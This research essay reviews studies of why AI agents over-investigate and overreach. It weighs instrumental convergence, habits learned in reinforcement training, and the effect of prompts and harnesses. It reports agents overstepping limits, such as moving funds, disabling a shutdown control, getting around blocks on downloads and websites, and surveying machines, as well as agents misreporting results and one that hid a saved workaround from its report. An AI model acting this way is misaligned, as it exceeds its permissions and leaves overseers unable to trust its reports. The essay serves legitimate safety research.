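So usefulness for the assigned task does influence what agents do, at least in some models. The study offers much less evidence for the strong version. One of the seven tasks gives a customer-support agent the chance to leave hidden notes for its own future sessions, which comes close to keeping information for later goals. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, and they caution that the behaviour they measured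 doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

### When something ordinary goes wrong

Agents went beyond their tasks much more often in *Agent Meltdowns* by Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026). They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and simulated seven everyday errors, including missing files, denied permissions and deleted web pages, with no attacker involved. Most runs used GPT-5, and the rest used other models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

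Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The researchers call this an accidental meltdown. Their list of unsafe actions includes surveying the machine or the web far beyond the request, opening unrelated local files, contacting strangers and making false claims about the result. A language model graded the runs. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the behaviour labels they checked, but a second model agreed with its meltdown verdicts on only 82% of sampled runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.

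A trial run shows how far an agent may go for a small goal. The user asked for a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent then collected and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained an AI safety benchmark with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved. Reading the files took the agent almost no effort but caused a good deal of trouble for the people responsible for the agent.

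When nothing went wrong, agents almost never behaved like this. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grader found two low-severity unsafe actions and one of medium severity. The rate per thousand steps was 0.41 without errors and 66.8 with them. The modest version would predict this, because an agent that already has the file gains little from looking elsewhere.

Errors also made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer on average than other runs with errors. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that meltdowns are associated with exploration. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with error-free runs, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to do something unsafe.

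They also ran GPT-5 at four levels of thinking effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Meltdowns occurred at every level, and more thinking didn't make them less frequent. More thinking should have reduced overreach if carelessness caused it. An agent that deliberately puts finishing the task first has no reason to stop after thinking longer, so the result fits a goal-based explanation. But it also fits a trained habit that the model's reasoning doesn't correct.

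The comparison between models tests the premise about capability more directly. Five of the 13 unsafe behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. Three of the five involve looking around: surveying the local machine, surveying the web and opening local files outside the task. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, because a better model can think of more places to look for the missing thing. However, all of these models come from one company, and Jha and colleagues suggest that it may have trained the newer ones more heavily on the relevant skills. They also ran the other models far fewer times than GPT-5.

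One run from a small pilot with Claude Code is relevant to the strong version's assumption about memory. The agent was blocked while trying to download a file, worked out the cause, saved its findings and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then sent it back to the task. It found a way past the block and saved instructions for repeating it in a memory that future agents would read. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. So an agent can carry useful information past the end of a run, and may do so without telling the user. However, this agent was still searching for the file when it saved the instructions, so it may have saved them only for that task.

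### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It groups the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. In the last two, Claude was plainly getting information that a restriction had blocked.

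Most of the cases in Anthropic's report were instances of what the company calls persistence, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases the report covers in detail came from tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection.

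These cases make it hard to dismiss the laboratory results as products of artificial test environments. They don't show how common the behaviour is, because Anthropic selected them and gave no rate for the four categories. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. According to the Korean summary, it also thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated more clearly which targets, actions and networks were allowed. Vague instructions could therefore be the real cause, but they also leave the agent to decide how far to go, and in these cases it decided in favour of finishing the task.

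Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It found that even in those incidents, the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". If so, they overreached in order to complete the assigned exercises, which is what the modest version claims. But a model that has practised many security exercises, where probing the surroundings is often how to succeed, may instead probe out of habit. Anthropic does treat probing as a problem in its own right, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to probe a testing environment aggressively or escape from it.

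### Breaking rules and reading files

Neither taking another team's credits nor submitting a form is reading, so someone could accept all of these findings and still deny that they have anything to do with over-investigation.

This objection is largely right about *Instrumental Choices*. The paper's seven shortcuts are actions such as moving funds, overriding a maintenance control or disabling a shutdown, and its main scores don't count how many files an agent reads. *Instrumental Choices* does support the premise that agents choose actions partly because those actions help with the task. An agent that sometimes takes a forbidden action for that reason is probably at least as willing to open a permitted file, but this is an inference from one kind of behaviour to another.

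The objection doesn't work against *Agent Meltdowns*, which counts several kinds of reading separately. When GPT-5 looked for a missing local file, the grader recorded 53 instances of out-of-scope file access in 72 runs across four harnesses. When a web page didn't exist, the grader recorded 150 instances of excessive web searching in 480 runs. Searching is a sensible response to a missing file, and the modest version explains why an agent would keep widening the search. It doesn't explain why 83 of the 150 web searching instances came from the HAL Generalist Agent and none from Claw Code, although both harnesses used the same model for the same requests.

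A narrower form of the objection is harder to answer. Jha and colleagues counted unsafe reading, mostly by agents that had run into trouble. The agent in the date-parsing example had run into no trouble and kept reading after it had found the bug. The error-free runs could have contained much needless but harmless reading, which the grader had no reason to record. GPT-5's surplus reading in *ContextBench* also came from ordinary repairs, with no error introduced to obstruct the agent. On the modest version, uncertainty and the low effort of reading could explain that surplus, but the behaviour of agents in trouble doesn't show whether they do.

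### A general tendency in a few models

Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for agents in general. In *Instrumental Choices*, however, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%) in which a model took the shortcut. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The overall rate is low because the official procedure worked in seven of the eight variants, so the agent had little to gain from a shortcut. In most of those variants, the policy also forbade the shortcut or was unclear. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave when they need another way to finish. The rate in blocked runs, 37 of 210 (17.6%), is more relevant. The zeros are weak evidence too, because each model had only 21 blocked runs. If those runs were independent, a model that took the shortcut 13% of the time would still have about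 a one in twenty chance of never taking it.

Models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. The researchers found only 11 transcripts in which the model clearly said so, and ten of those were runs without the shortcut. However, models may notice a test without mentioning it.

The concentration in two models is a more serious problem for the view. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut at almost the same rate, 17.3% and 16.7%, although Pro is the more capable model. Something shared in their training at Google seems a better explanation than capability. Their behaviour was also easy to change. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Three changes each cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report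 that it couldn't continue.

A defender of the goal-based view can reply that the thesis concerns what agents have reason to do, and that training can give them stronger reasons not to do it. GPT-5.5 may have seen that the other team's credits would solve its problem and declined to take them because the policy prohibited it. On this account, the desire to finish is common across models, but they differ in how much weight they give to rules. *Agent Meltdowns* offers some support for this, since its requests were simple and came without detailed workplace policies, and meltdowns occurred in every combination of model and harness that the researchers tested.

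The reply is reasonable, but a defender could use it to explain almost any result by attributing every overreach to the goal and every restraint to an aversion. It is therefore only useful if it makes predictions. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 held back only because a rule forbade the shortcut, they should read about as widely as the Gemini models when extra files would help with the task and no rule forbids reading them. If they still read much less and do the task equally well, differences in training would be a better explanation than a shared drive to gather information.

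## The case that over-investigation is a habit learned in training

An agent can read far more than it needs without considering how useful each file is. If training has made reading a default, the agent opens the deployment settings because similar reading coincided with reward during training. The large differences between models in *Instrumental Choices* would then be unsurprising, since each company trains its models differently.

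The trained-thoroughness explanation depends on graders that penalize missed facts but rarely penalize extra checks. This applies to research as well as coding, since a research answer that lacks a key fact also scores badly, while an unnecessary search usually doesn't change the score. A model trained with such graders on many kinds of task should therefore also make extra checks in kinds of work it never trained on.

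The orientation-habit explanation is specific to coding. Each training episode puts the agent into an unfamiliar repository, so starting with the same survey of the code can earn reward in nearly every episode. Later, the agent repeats the survey even when the failing test already shows where the fault is.

### How one score credits every action

RL for coding agents usually judges a run only by its result. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a typical arrangement. The model attempts the same task eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the repository. After each attempt, a program called a verifier runs tests, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. In its simplest form, the update to the model then follows the policy gradient

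$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t}), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

$G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, takes action $a_{i,t}$ at step $t$ given the context $c_{i,t}$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage $A_i$ determines how far to move the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $A_i$ is negative. $A_i$ has no index $t$, so every action in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it found the bug or opened an irrelevant file. Du and colleagues use a refinement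 that limits the size of each update but still assigns one advantage to the whole attempt.

Suppose four of the eight attempts pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt has −1. The agent read the shell history in three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, and the history never contained anything useful.

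| | Passed (+1 each) | Failed (−1 each) | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shell history | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Did not read it | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes the agent more likely to read the shell history next time, although the history did not affect any of the results.

### Why a useless read doesn't spread by itself

That outcome was luck, and the reverse is equally likely. Four passes can be distributed among eight attempts in 70 ways, all equally likely if the read has no effect on success. In 16 of them, three of the four attempts with the read pass, as in the table. In another 16, only one does. In 36, two pass, and in the last two, either all four pass or all four fail. The average net credit is zero, so over many groups a useless read should become neither more nor less common. Luck might establish a useless habit in one model, but it would not give models from different companies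 the same habit.

More generally, suppose a share $p$ of attempts contain the read, and that these pass at a rate $s_1$ while the others pass at a rate $s_0$. In a large group, the average credit per attempt, before the division by the standard deviation, is

$$p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

A read therefore becomes more common only if attempts that include it pass more often than attempts that don't. A useless read can meet this condition if the agent usually makes it together with useful ones. Suppose an agent surveys ten files in half of its attempts and none in the other half. Only one of the files matters, but surveying raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. Each of the ten reads then gets the same average credit, $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. Training can separate the useful read from the others only if the agent sometimes opens that file alone. Once the agent surveys in 99% of its attempts,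 $p(1-p)$ has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01, so training has little variation to learn from and the routine could become fixed.

The other possible cause is that the reward doesn't penalize reading. If developers subtracted a small penalty for every read, a useless read would get negative credit on average and would gradually disappear. A penalty of less than 0.02 per file wouldn't eliminate the ten-file survey, as long as the agent always opened the ten together. Without any penalty, RL neither removes nor adds to the useless reading that a model picked up in earlier training. The lack of a penalty can therefore explain why useless reading persists, but useless reading grows only if it is bundled with useful reading.

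If all eight attempts at an easy task pass, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model, however many files the agent opened. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, every attempt had the same result in 44.7% of groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last. Developers also remove such tasks beforehand. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that a screening model solved one to three times in four attempts. The date-parsing bug would probably have been too easy to keep. Agents therefore pick up their habits about how much to read from tasks they sometimes fail, and a reward for the result alone can't teach them to read less on tasks they always solve.

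However, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that RL on reasoning problems amplified useful behaviours and suppressed others, and that the behaviours a model already had strongly affected how much it improved. The credit formula predicts this selective effect when useful and useless behaviours vary separately. The habit explanation depends on useful and useless file reads varying together.

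### Reading more as training goes on

In two studies from 2026, agents read more as RL progressed. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) made 5,545 training tasks from open-source code by removing a working feature and asking the agent to rebuild it. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks, with a reward that depended only on hidden tests. The number of different read and search requests before the agent's first edit rose from 27.2 early in training to 40.1 late.

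The model's pass rate on a reserved set of tasks also rose, from 35.0% to 44.7% at its best. But the extra reading had no clear connection with success. When Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task from the same stage of training, those with more exploration passed only 0.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7). Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 points more often (1.8 to 6.6).

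Exploration grew by almost half, which is a little puzzling if it hardly helped. The benefit may be real but too small for this comparison to detect, since the interval allows for 3.7 points. Training may also have reinforced the extra requests along with other behaviour that did help. Or the agent may have learned to read until more reading stopped helping. When reading carries no penalty, that is the best stopping point, and attempts that stop a little earlier or later should do about equally well. An agent that weighed the value of information would stop in the same place, so the finding doesn't favour habit over calculation.

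It also doesn't show that 40 requests were too many. Ye and colleagues preferred tasks that required reasoning across the codebase, and about two thirds of the reference solutions change at least two source files. An agent trained on such tasks had good reason to look around. The habit explanation predicts that it would look around just as much on simpler tasks, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

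Du and colleagues trained a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In the OpenHands harness, the average number of files it examined before its first edit doubled from 3.45 to 6.92. Some of this probably helped, because the share of validation attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%. However, the share that used up their budget on repetition without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. With the same model, tasks and input limit, the amount of text per attempt more than doubled in OpenHands but grew by only about a quarter in Claude Code. So the size of the change didn't depend only on the training reward.

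Some developers also train search as a separate skill. *CodeScout* (2026) uses RL to teach agents to find the code relevant to a task using only an ordinary terminal, and its models match or outperform models 2 to 18 times their size. Because searching is the task in this training, agents could easily carry the habit over to work where they also have to fix the code.

### What happens when searching has a price

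Neither coding study penalized agents for reading, so neither shows whether the lack of a penalty matters. Research on question-answering agents is more informative. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could answer from memory or use a search tool, and at first they rewarded only the answer. By step 50, the model almost never answered without searching. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and reached about half. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. An agent that weighed the usefulness of each search should have searched less as it became able to answer more questions from memory.

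A flat penalty for every search made the model search less, but its accuracy fell below that of the version with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. Tang and colleagues then had the model attempt each question both with and without the search tool. If it could reliably answer from memory, they penalized every search. If it needed to search, they penalized only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. The penalty applied only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy had stopped improving.

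With this targeted penalty, a seven-billion-parameter model made 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% correctly. The most accurate rival, from *HiPRAG* (2025), made 2.19 searches per question and answered 49.8% correctly. More than half of the rival's searches therefore added about one percentage point of accuracy. This is good evidence that surplus searching can persist because nothing in training discourages it.

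*HiPRAG* also supports the premise that graders punish omissions more than extra searches. It warns that penalising reasoning steps that are correct but incomplete tends to make agents over-search. An agent can avoid that penalty by looking everything up, including what it already knows.

But rewarding only the result seems to regulate search poorly, since it can produce too little searching as well as too much. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes agents trained this way that repeat the same query, and others that never search, even for questions that require it. These studies also trained and tested their agents on the same kind of work, so they show that similar pressure exists outside coding, but not that a habit learned in one domain spreads to another.

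### Nothing to leave alone

Training doesn't penalize agents for how many files they open or for which ones. The repositories in these training sets come from open-source projects and run in isolated containers, so they rarely contain a colleague's private notes or a working key to a production database. An agent could open every file in thousands of them without reading anything that someone wanted to keep private.

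Material that gave away the answer was off limits. Before Du and colleagues added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the finished repair, in 4.6% to 20.5% of attempts, and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. Du and colleagues responded by hiding the history, restricting the network and withholding the tests until grading. Ye and colleagues deleted leftover copies of the removed code and discarded tasks that still leaked the answer.

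These measures were sensible, because RL in hackable environments would have rewarded the snooping. But they work by removing the forbidden files, so the agent doesn't practise leaving alone a file it could open. If this were its only training, it would have no reason to treat a credentials file differently from any other configuration file. Companies do train their models in other ways, and the restraint of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *Instrumental Choices* suggests that some of that training works. The habit explanation therefore accounts for the agent's reading of the credentials file only if such restraint in taking actions doesn't carry over to reading.

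### Code that agents find and don't use

If agents read out of habit, that should show in what they do with what they read. *ContextBench*, published in February 2026, measures this for bug repairs in 66 repositories and eight programming languages. To decide which code a repair needed, developers started from the known solution and traced what it depended on. They then gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts to write a working repair. If any attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed redundant code from the selection. If none did, other developers marked the code again, and they eventually agreed on a version.

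The resulting standard is fairly stable. For 82 bugs with more than one valid repair, the code needed for the different repairs overlapped by about 95% on average. But unlike the agents, the developers knew the solution, so code that counts as surplus may still have helped an agent rule something out.

Before submitting a repair, each agent had to list the code it had relied on. The recall and precision scores apply only to this list, not to everything the agent opened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher recall than precision whether counted by files, blocks or lines (0.588 against 0.374 for lines). GPT-5 did too for blocks and lines, but about 71% of the files on its list were needed, so much of its surplus was extra lines in relevant files. It typically read about 119 lines at a time, so the surplus seems to come more from reading in large chunks than from opening unrelated files.

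*ContextBench* also measures how much of the needed code an agent saw but left off its final list. The share was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. Finding the right code was only part of the problem, and opening more files would not have helped these models use what they had already found.

The figures for rereading are better evidence about habit. On average, between 49% (GPT-5) and 71% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the code an agent viewed at each step was code it had seen before. An ideal agent would gain nothing from rereading an unchanged file if the text was still in its conversation. But real models may use recent text better than older text, and an agent that has just edited a file has a good reason to look at it again.

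An agent also may not need to read much more once it has found the bug. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right files for 70 bugs and one chance to write each repair. The model fixed 19 bugs when given whole files, and 25 when given little more than the code that needed editing, which was about a quarter as much text. The difference could be chance ($p = 0.07$), and the trimmed files also showed the model where to edit. Still, the result suggests that the agent in the date-parsing example, which already knew what was wrong with the parser, had little to gain from reading on. Experiments that give an agent the solution at the start test this more directly.

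### Telling thoroughness from orientation

The two habits should leave different patterns. Thoroughness should appear in many domains and throughout a run, including after the main work is finished. An orientation habit should be strongest in code and should come before the first edit. Ye and colleagues measured both kinds of behaviour, on their training tasks and on three outside benchmarks:

| Tasks | Read and search requests before the first edit | Different checks after the last edit |
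|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 27.2 → 40.1 (+47%) | 2.03 → 2.53 (+25%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 23.1 → 35.5 (+54%) | 0.80 → 0.96 (+20%) |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 55.7 → 83.6 (+50%) | 0.93 → 0.99 (+6%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 11.9 → 16.8 (+41%) | 2.01 → 2.61 (+30%) |

Early reading grew more than late checking everywhere, and on ProgramBench late checking hardly grew at all. Runs on ProgramBench became shorter, falling from 155 turns to 123, even though early reading increased. This favours a habit of getting oriented at the start. But the agent had more to gain from early reading in the training tasks, so a single disposition to check wherever checking helps could have produced the same pattern.

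Du and colleagues' results point more towards thoroughness, since their agents became more careful at both the start and the end of a run. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%.

Early exploration and late checking can also differ between models from one company. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start than earlier models and may gather extensive context without being asked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model checks its own work unprompted. It advises developers to delete instructions to verify, because they cause over-verification and removing them doesn't lower quality. These advice pages give no measurements, but they suggest that the two behaviors are partly separate defaults.

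None of this tests whether the orientation habit and trained thoroughness spread beyond software, which is the clearest difference between them. A researcher could ask a coding agent to reconcile a folder of invoices and see whether it surveys the folder first, checks its totals at the end, or does both. *RepoMirage* (2026) measures exploration as the share of steps before the first edit, and the same measure would work for invoices. If the orientation habit is specific to code, that share should be much lower for invoices than for a repository. Trained thoroughness should produce extra checking in both.

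In the date-parsing example, the agent found the fault before it opened the unrelated files. That order fits thoroughness somewhat better than an initial survey of the files, which would normally come before the diagnosis.

### Convergence by selection and by planning

A defender of the instrumental-convergence view could accept everything so far and say that it proves their point, because surveying spreads in training by helping with nearly every task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls an action convergently instrumental if it helps to achieve a range of objectives, which doesn't require the agent to plan. The paper also mentions that computer-vision networks reliably learn to detect edges, which implies that edge detection is useful for many visual tasks. The networks learn this without working out that edges would be useful. If agents from every company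 likewise learn to investigate their surroundings because it helps with many tasks, they have converged on an instrumental behaviour through training instead of reasoning.

This is the strongest objection to treating habit and instrumental convergence as competing explanations, and it is correct as a point about definitions. In convergence by selection, an agent has a behaviour because it was useful in past runs. In convergence by planning, the agent takes an action because it has worked out that the action would be useful now. Both can produce the same file reads in a trajectory, but they support different predictions.

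This kind of selection rewards only what helps within an episode. The verifier checks the repository at the end of the attempt, so an agent earns nothing for keeping a key that would be useful next week. Such training can favour task-bound information seeking, but it does not directly favour open-ended information seeking. An agent that plans for goals beyond its task, however, has a reason to keep the key. Convergence by selection therefore supports the modest version of the goal-based view but not the strong one. That could change if developers trained agents on long series of tasks with a shared memory, because saving information for later would then earn reward.

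This training also covers a narrow range of goals. The coding tasks differ in content, but they all end with hidden tests, so an orientation habit shows convergence across repositories more than across final goals. Trained thoroughness would be a better example of instrumental convergence if it covered research and office work as well as code.

Selection might also produce planning if training replaced separate reading routines with the kind of general motivation the behavioral selection essay describes. If RL on checkable tasks regularly did this, models might express more instrumental reasoning as training went on.

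In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for such a trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published versions from many stages of training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts, on themes such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model classified each answer by whether it expressed instrumental reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in RL and then fell to 11.8% in the final version.

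So RL didn't steadily strengthen this kind of reasoning, which counts somewhat against the idea that RL turns habits into general instrumental planning. The evidence is limited because the prompts asked for written answers and had nothing to do with reading files. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak and 69% on average. Alparslan and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off some reasoning the judge would have counted.

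### What each reading implies for stronger agents

If over-investigation is an orientation habit, greater capability alone shouldn't make it more dangerous. Developers could weaken the habit by including familiar repositories and immediately obvious faults in training, and by penalizing unnecessary reading. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty has to be selective, because a uniform penalty may also discourage the reading that agents need.

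Thoroughness learned in training would be harder to contain. Agents would carry the habit into mailboxes, medical records and company accounts, and would open more private material as their access grew. They could copy that material into a log or a report without having any use for it. The obvious remedy is to train agents on tasks where some of the available files are irrelevant and private, and to lower the score when an agent opens them.

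If training selects for over-investigation, the scope of the training environments is the thing to watch. Longer episodes, lasting memory and machines shared between agents would all widen the range of information that helps an agent earn reward. Developers who trained on such environments could independently produce agents that collect and keep information, without intending to.

If agents already plan their reading, penalizing it in training may have less lasting effect. A habit that training has removed should stay weak after the penalty ends, at least until new training rebuilds it. An agent that had only adjusted to the penalty would start reading widely again as soon as it could tell the penalty was gone.

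## The case that prompts and surrounding software produce it

An agent may also read widely because someone told it to. Developers write instructions to stop agents from acting on too little information, and agents follow them even on tasks where they already know enough. In the date-parsing example, the user asked only for a repair, but the agent also received a system prompt, perhaps a project instruction file, and tools with rules about when it could use them. If these account for the extra reading, over-investigation is weak evidence about the agent's goals, and developers could mostly fix it by editing instructions and settings.

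### Instructions to look around

Published guidance for developers contains many instructions of this kind. Anthropic offers a sample prompt to stop agents from guessing about code. It includes the line "you MUST read the file before answering", which applies when the user mentions a specific file. Under the same prompt, the agent must investigate relevant files before answering any question about the codebase, unless it is certain of the answer. The agent has to decide which files are relevant, and if it is rarely certain, it will open a lot of them.

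For long jobs that continue in a fresh session, Anthropic suggests starting the agent with instructions such as "Review progress.txt, tests.json, and the git logs". An agent given these instructions would open notes and records at the start of every session, even if training had not taught it to.

A prompt that once kept an agent from acting on too little information can cause over-investigation after a model upgrade, even if nobody has edited it. Anthropic warns that telling an agent to use a tool "if in doubt" makes newer models use it too often, because developers wrote such lines for older models that used their tools too little. It advises instead telling the agent to use the tool when that would improve its understanding of the problem.

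Some instructions also tell agents to keep information for later. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving the model a place to record lessons from previous runs, and Claude Code now saves memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). An agent that collects and stores background on a project in such a harness may simply be doing what its developers asked. Evidence for the strong version of the goal-based view therefore has to come from agents without these instructions.

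### Tools, approval rules and effort settings

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code has 43 separate tools. None of them uses numerical representations of text to search code by meaning. Agents search for matching words or file names and open what they find. A file can contain a matching word and still be irrelevant, so this way of searching leads to some unnecessary reading. A tool that also points out what is probably irrelevant can reduce it, as Jivrajani and colleagues found with database tables.

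The harness's approval rules, which set what needs the user's permission, also matter. If every edit needs permission but no read does, an agent can keep working without interruption only by reading. Approval rules also tend to focus on damage. Anthropic's sample wording encourages local, reversible actions and calls for confirmation before actions that are destructive or visible to others. Opening a credentials file is neither, so an agent could open one without breaking the rule.

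The harness may also set the model's effort level. Claude Code raised the default for Opus 4.7 to xhigh for users who hadn't chosen a level, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Anthropic says that higher effort on routine work can lead a later model, Fable 5, to gather more context than the task needs. A user who has never changed the effort setting could therefore get an agent that reads more than it should.

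### What instruction files do to reading

The best measurements of how instructions affect reading come from studies of AGENTS.md and similar files, which tell agents how to work in a particular repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less popular ones. Agents attempted each task both without an instruction file and with one generated by an agent. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the file the project's developers had written.

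On those 138 tasks, agents averaged about 31 steps without a file and about 35 with either kind. With a file, they searched more, read more files and ran more tests. Generated files raised costs by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, but neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. So most of the additional activity was unnecessary for passing the tests.

Many instruction files include an overview of the repository, but agents given one took about as long to reach a file that needed changing as they did without it, even though an overview should reduce the need to explore. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer. It ran several commands to find the instruction files and then read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put their text into the conversation. It did this only when such files existed, so their presence triggered reading that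 gave the agent no new information.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a different result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted those and two more. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions: no instructions, the full AGENTS.md text in the prompt, and a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Success rates ranged from 53% to 56% for Claude and from 53% to 59% for Codex. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions, and Claude's average didn't change significantly either.

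In both studies, these files did little for success, and the results on activity differ less than they seem to. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Codex with GPT-5.2 also changed very little, from 12.1 steps to 13.1 or 13.6 on the less popular projects and from 12.5 to 12.7 on the popular ones. Khatri's sample was probably too small to detect a modest change in Claude. Khatri also deleted AGENTS.md from the workspace after copying it into the prompt, so no agent could go looking for it as GPT-5.1 mini did. The number of tool calls could also stay constant while agents shifted from one kind of call to another.

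The content of the file may matter more than its presence. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without instructions, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the reference pages. The comparison covers only four tasks and the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.25$), but an agent could reasonably run a check less often after learning that it is slow.

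### When the prompt doesn't state the limits

Users rarely list the files an agent should leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that omission matters, using OverEager-Gen, the benchmark that preceded SNARE. The study covers about 7,500 trials of the benchmark's 500 scenarios in four harnesses.

In a separate experiment, they gave Claude Code two versions of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Removing that statement raised the share of runs with overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

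These increases probably overstate the usual effect. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and with another random seed MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in only 6.6% of runs without the statement. In the main benchmark, whose 500 scenarios also vary in wording, files and distractions, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs when nothing indicated the limits and in 11.8% when the prompt stated them explicitly. This difference could easily be due to chance. GLM-4.6 still crossed the stated limits in about one run in eight, which a lack of clear instructions can't explain.

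The choice of harness made a larger difference in the main benchmark:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its policy of asking before it continues, and call the other three harnesses permissive. But they had turned off confirmation requests for these runs, including those in OpenHands, so an approval step can't have stopped the agents. Something else in OpenHands must explain the low rates, perhaps its system prompt or its tools. Rates in OpenHands also aren't always low, since the pair with the highest rate in SNARE used it. The table is therefore poor evidence that ask-first harnesses prevent overreach. It is still good evidence that the software around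 the model affects overreach, since Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses.

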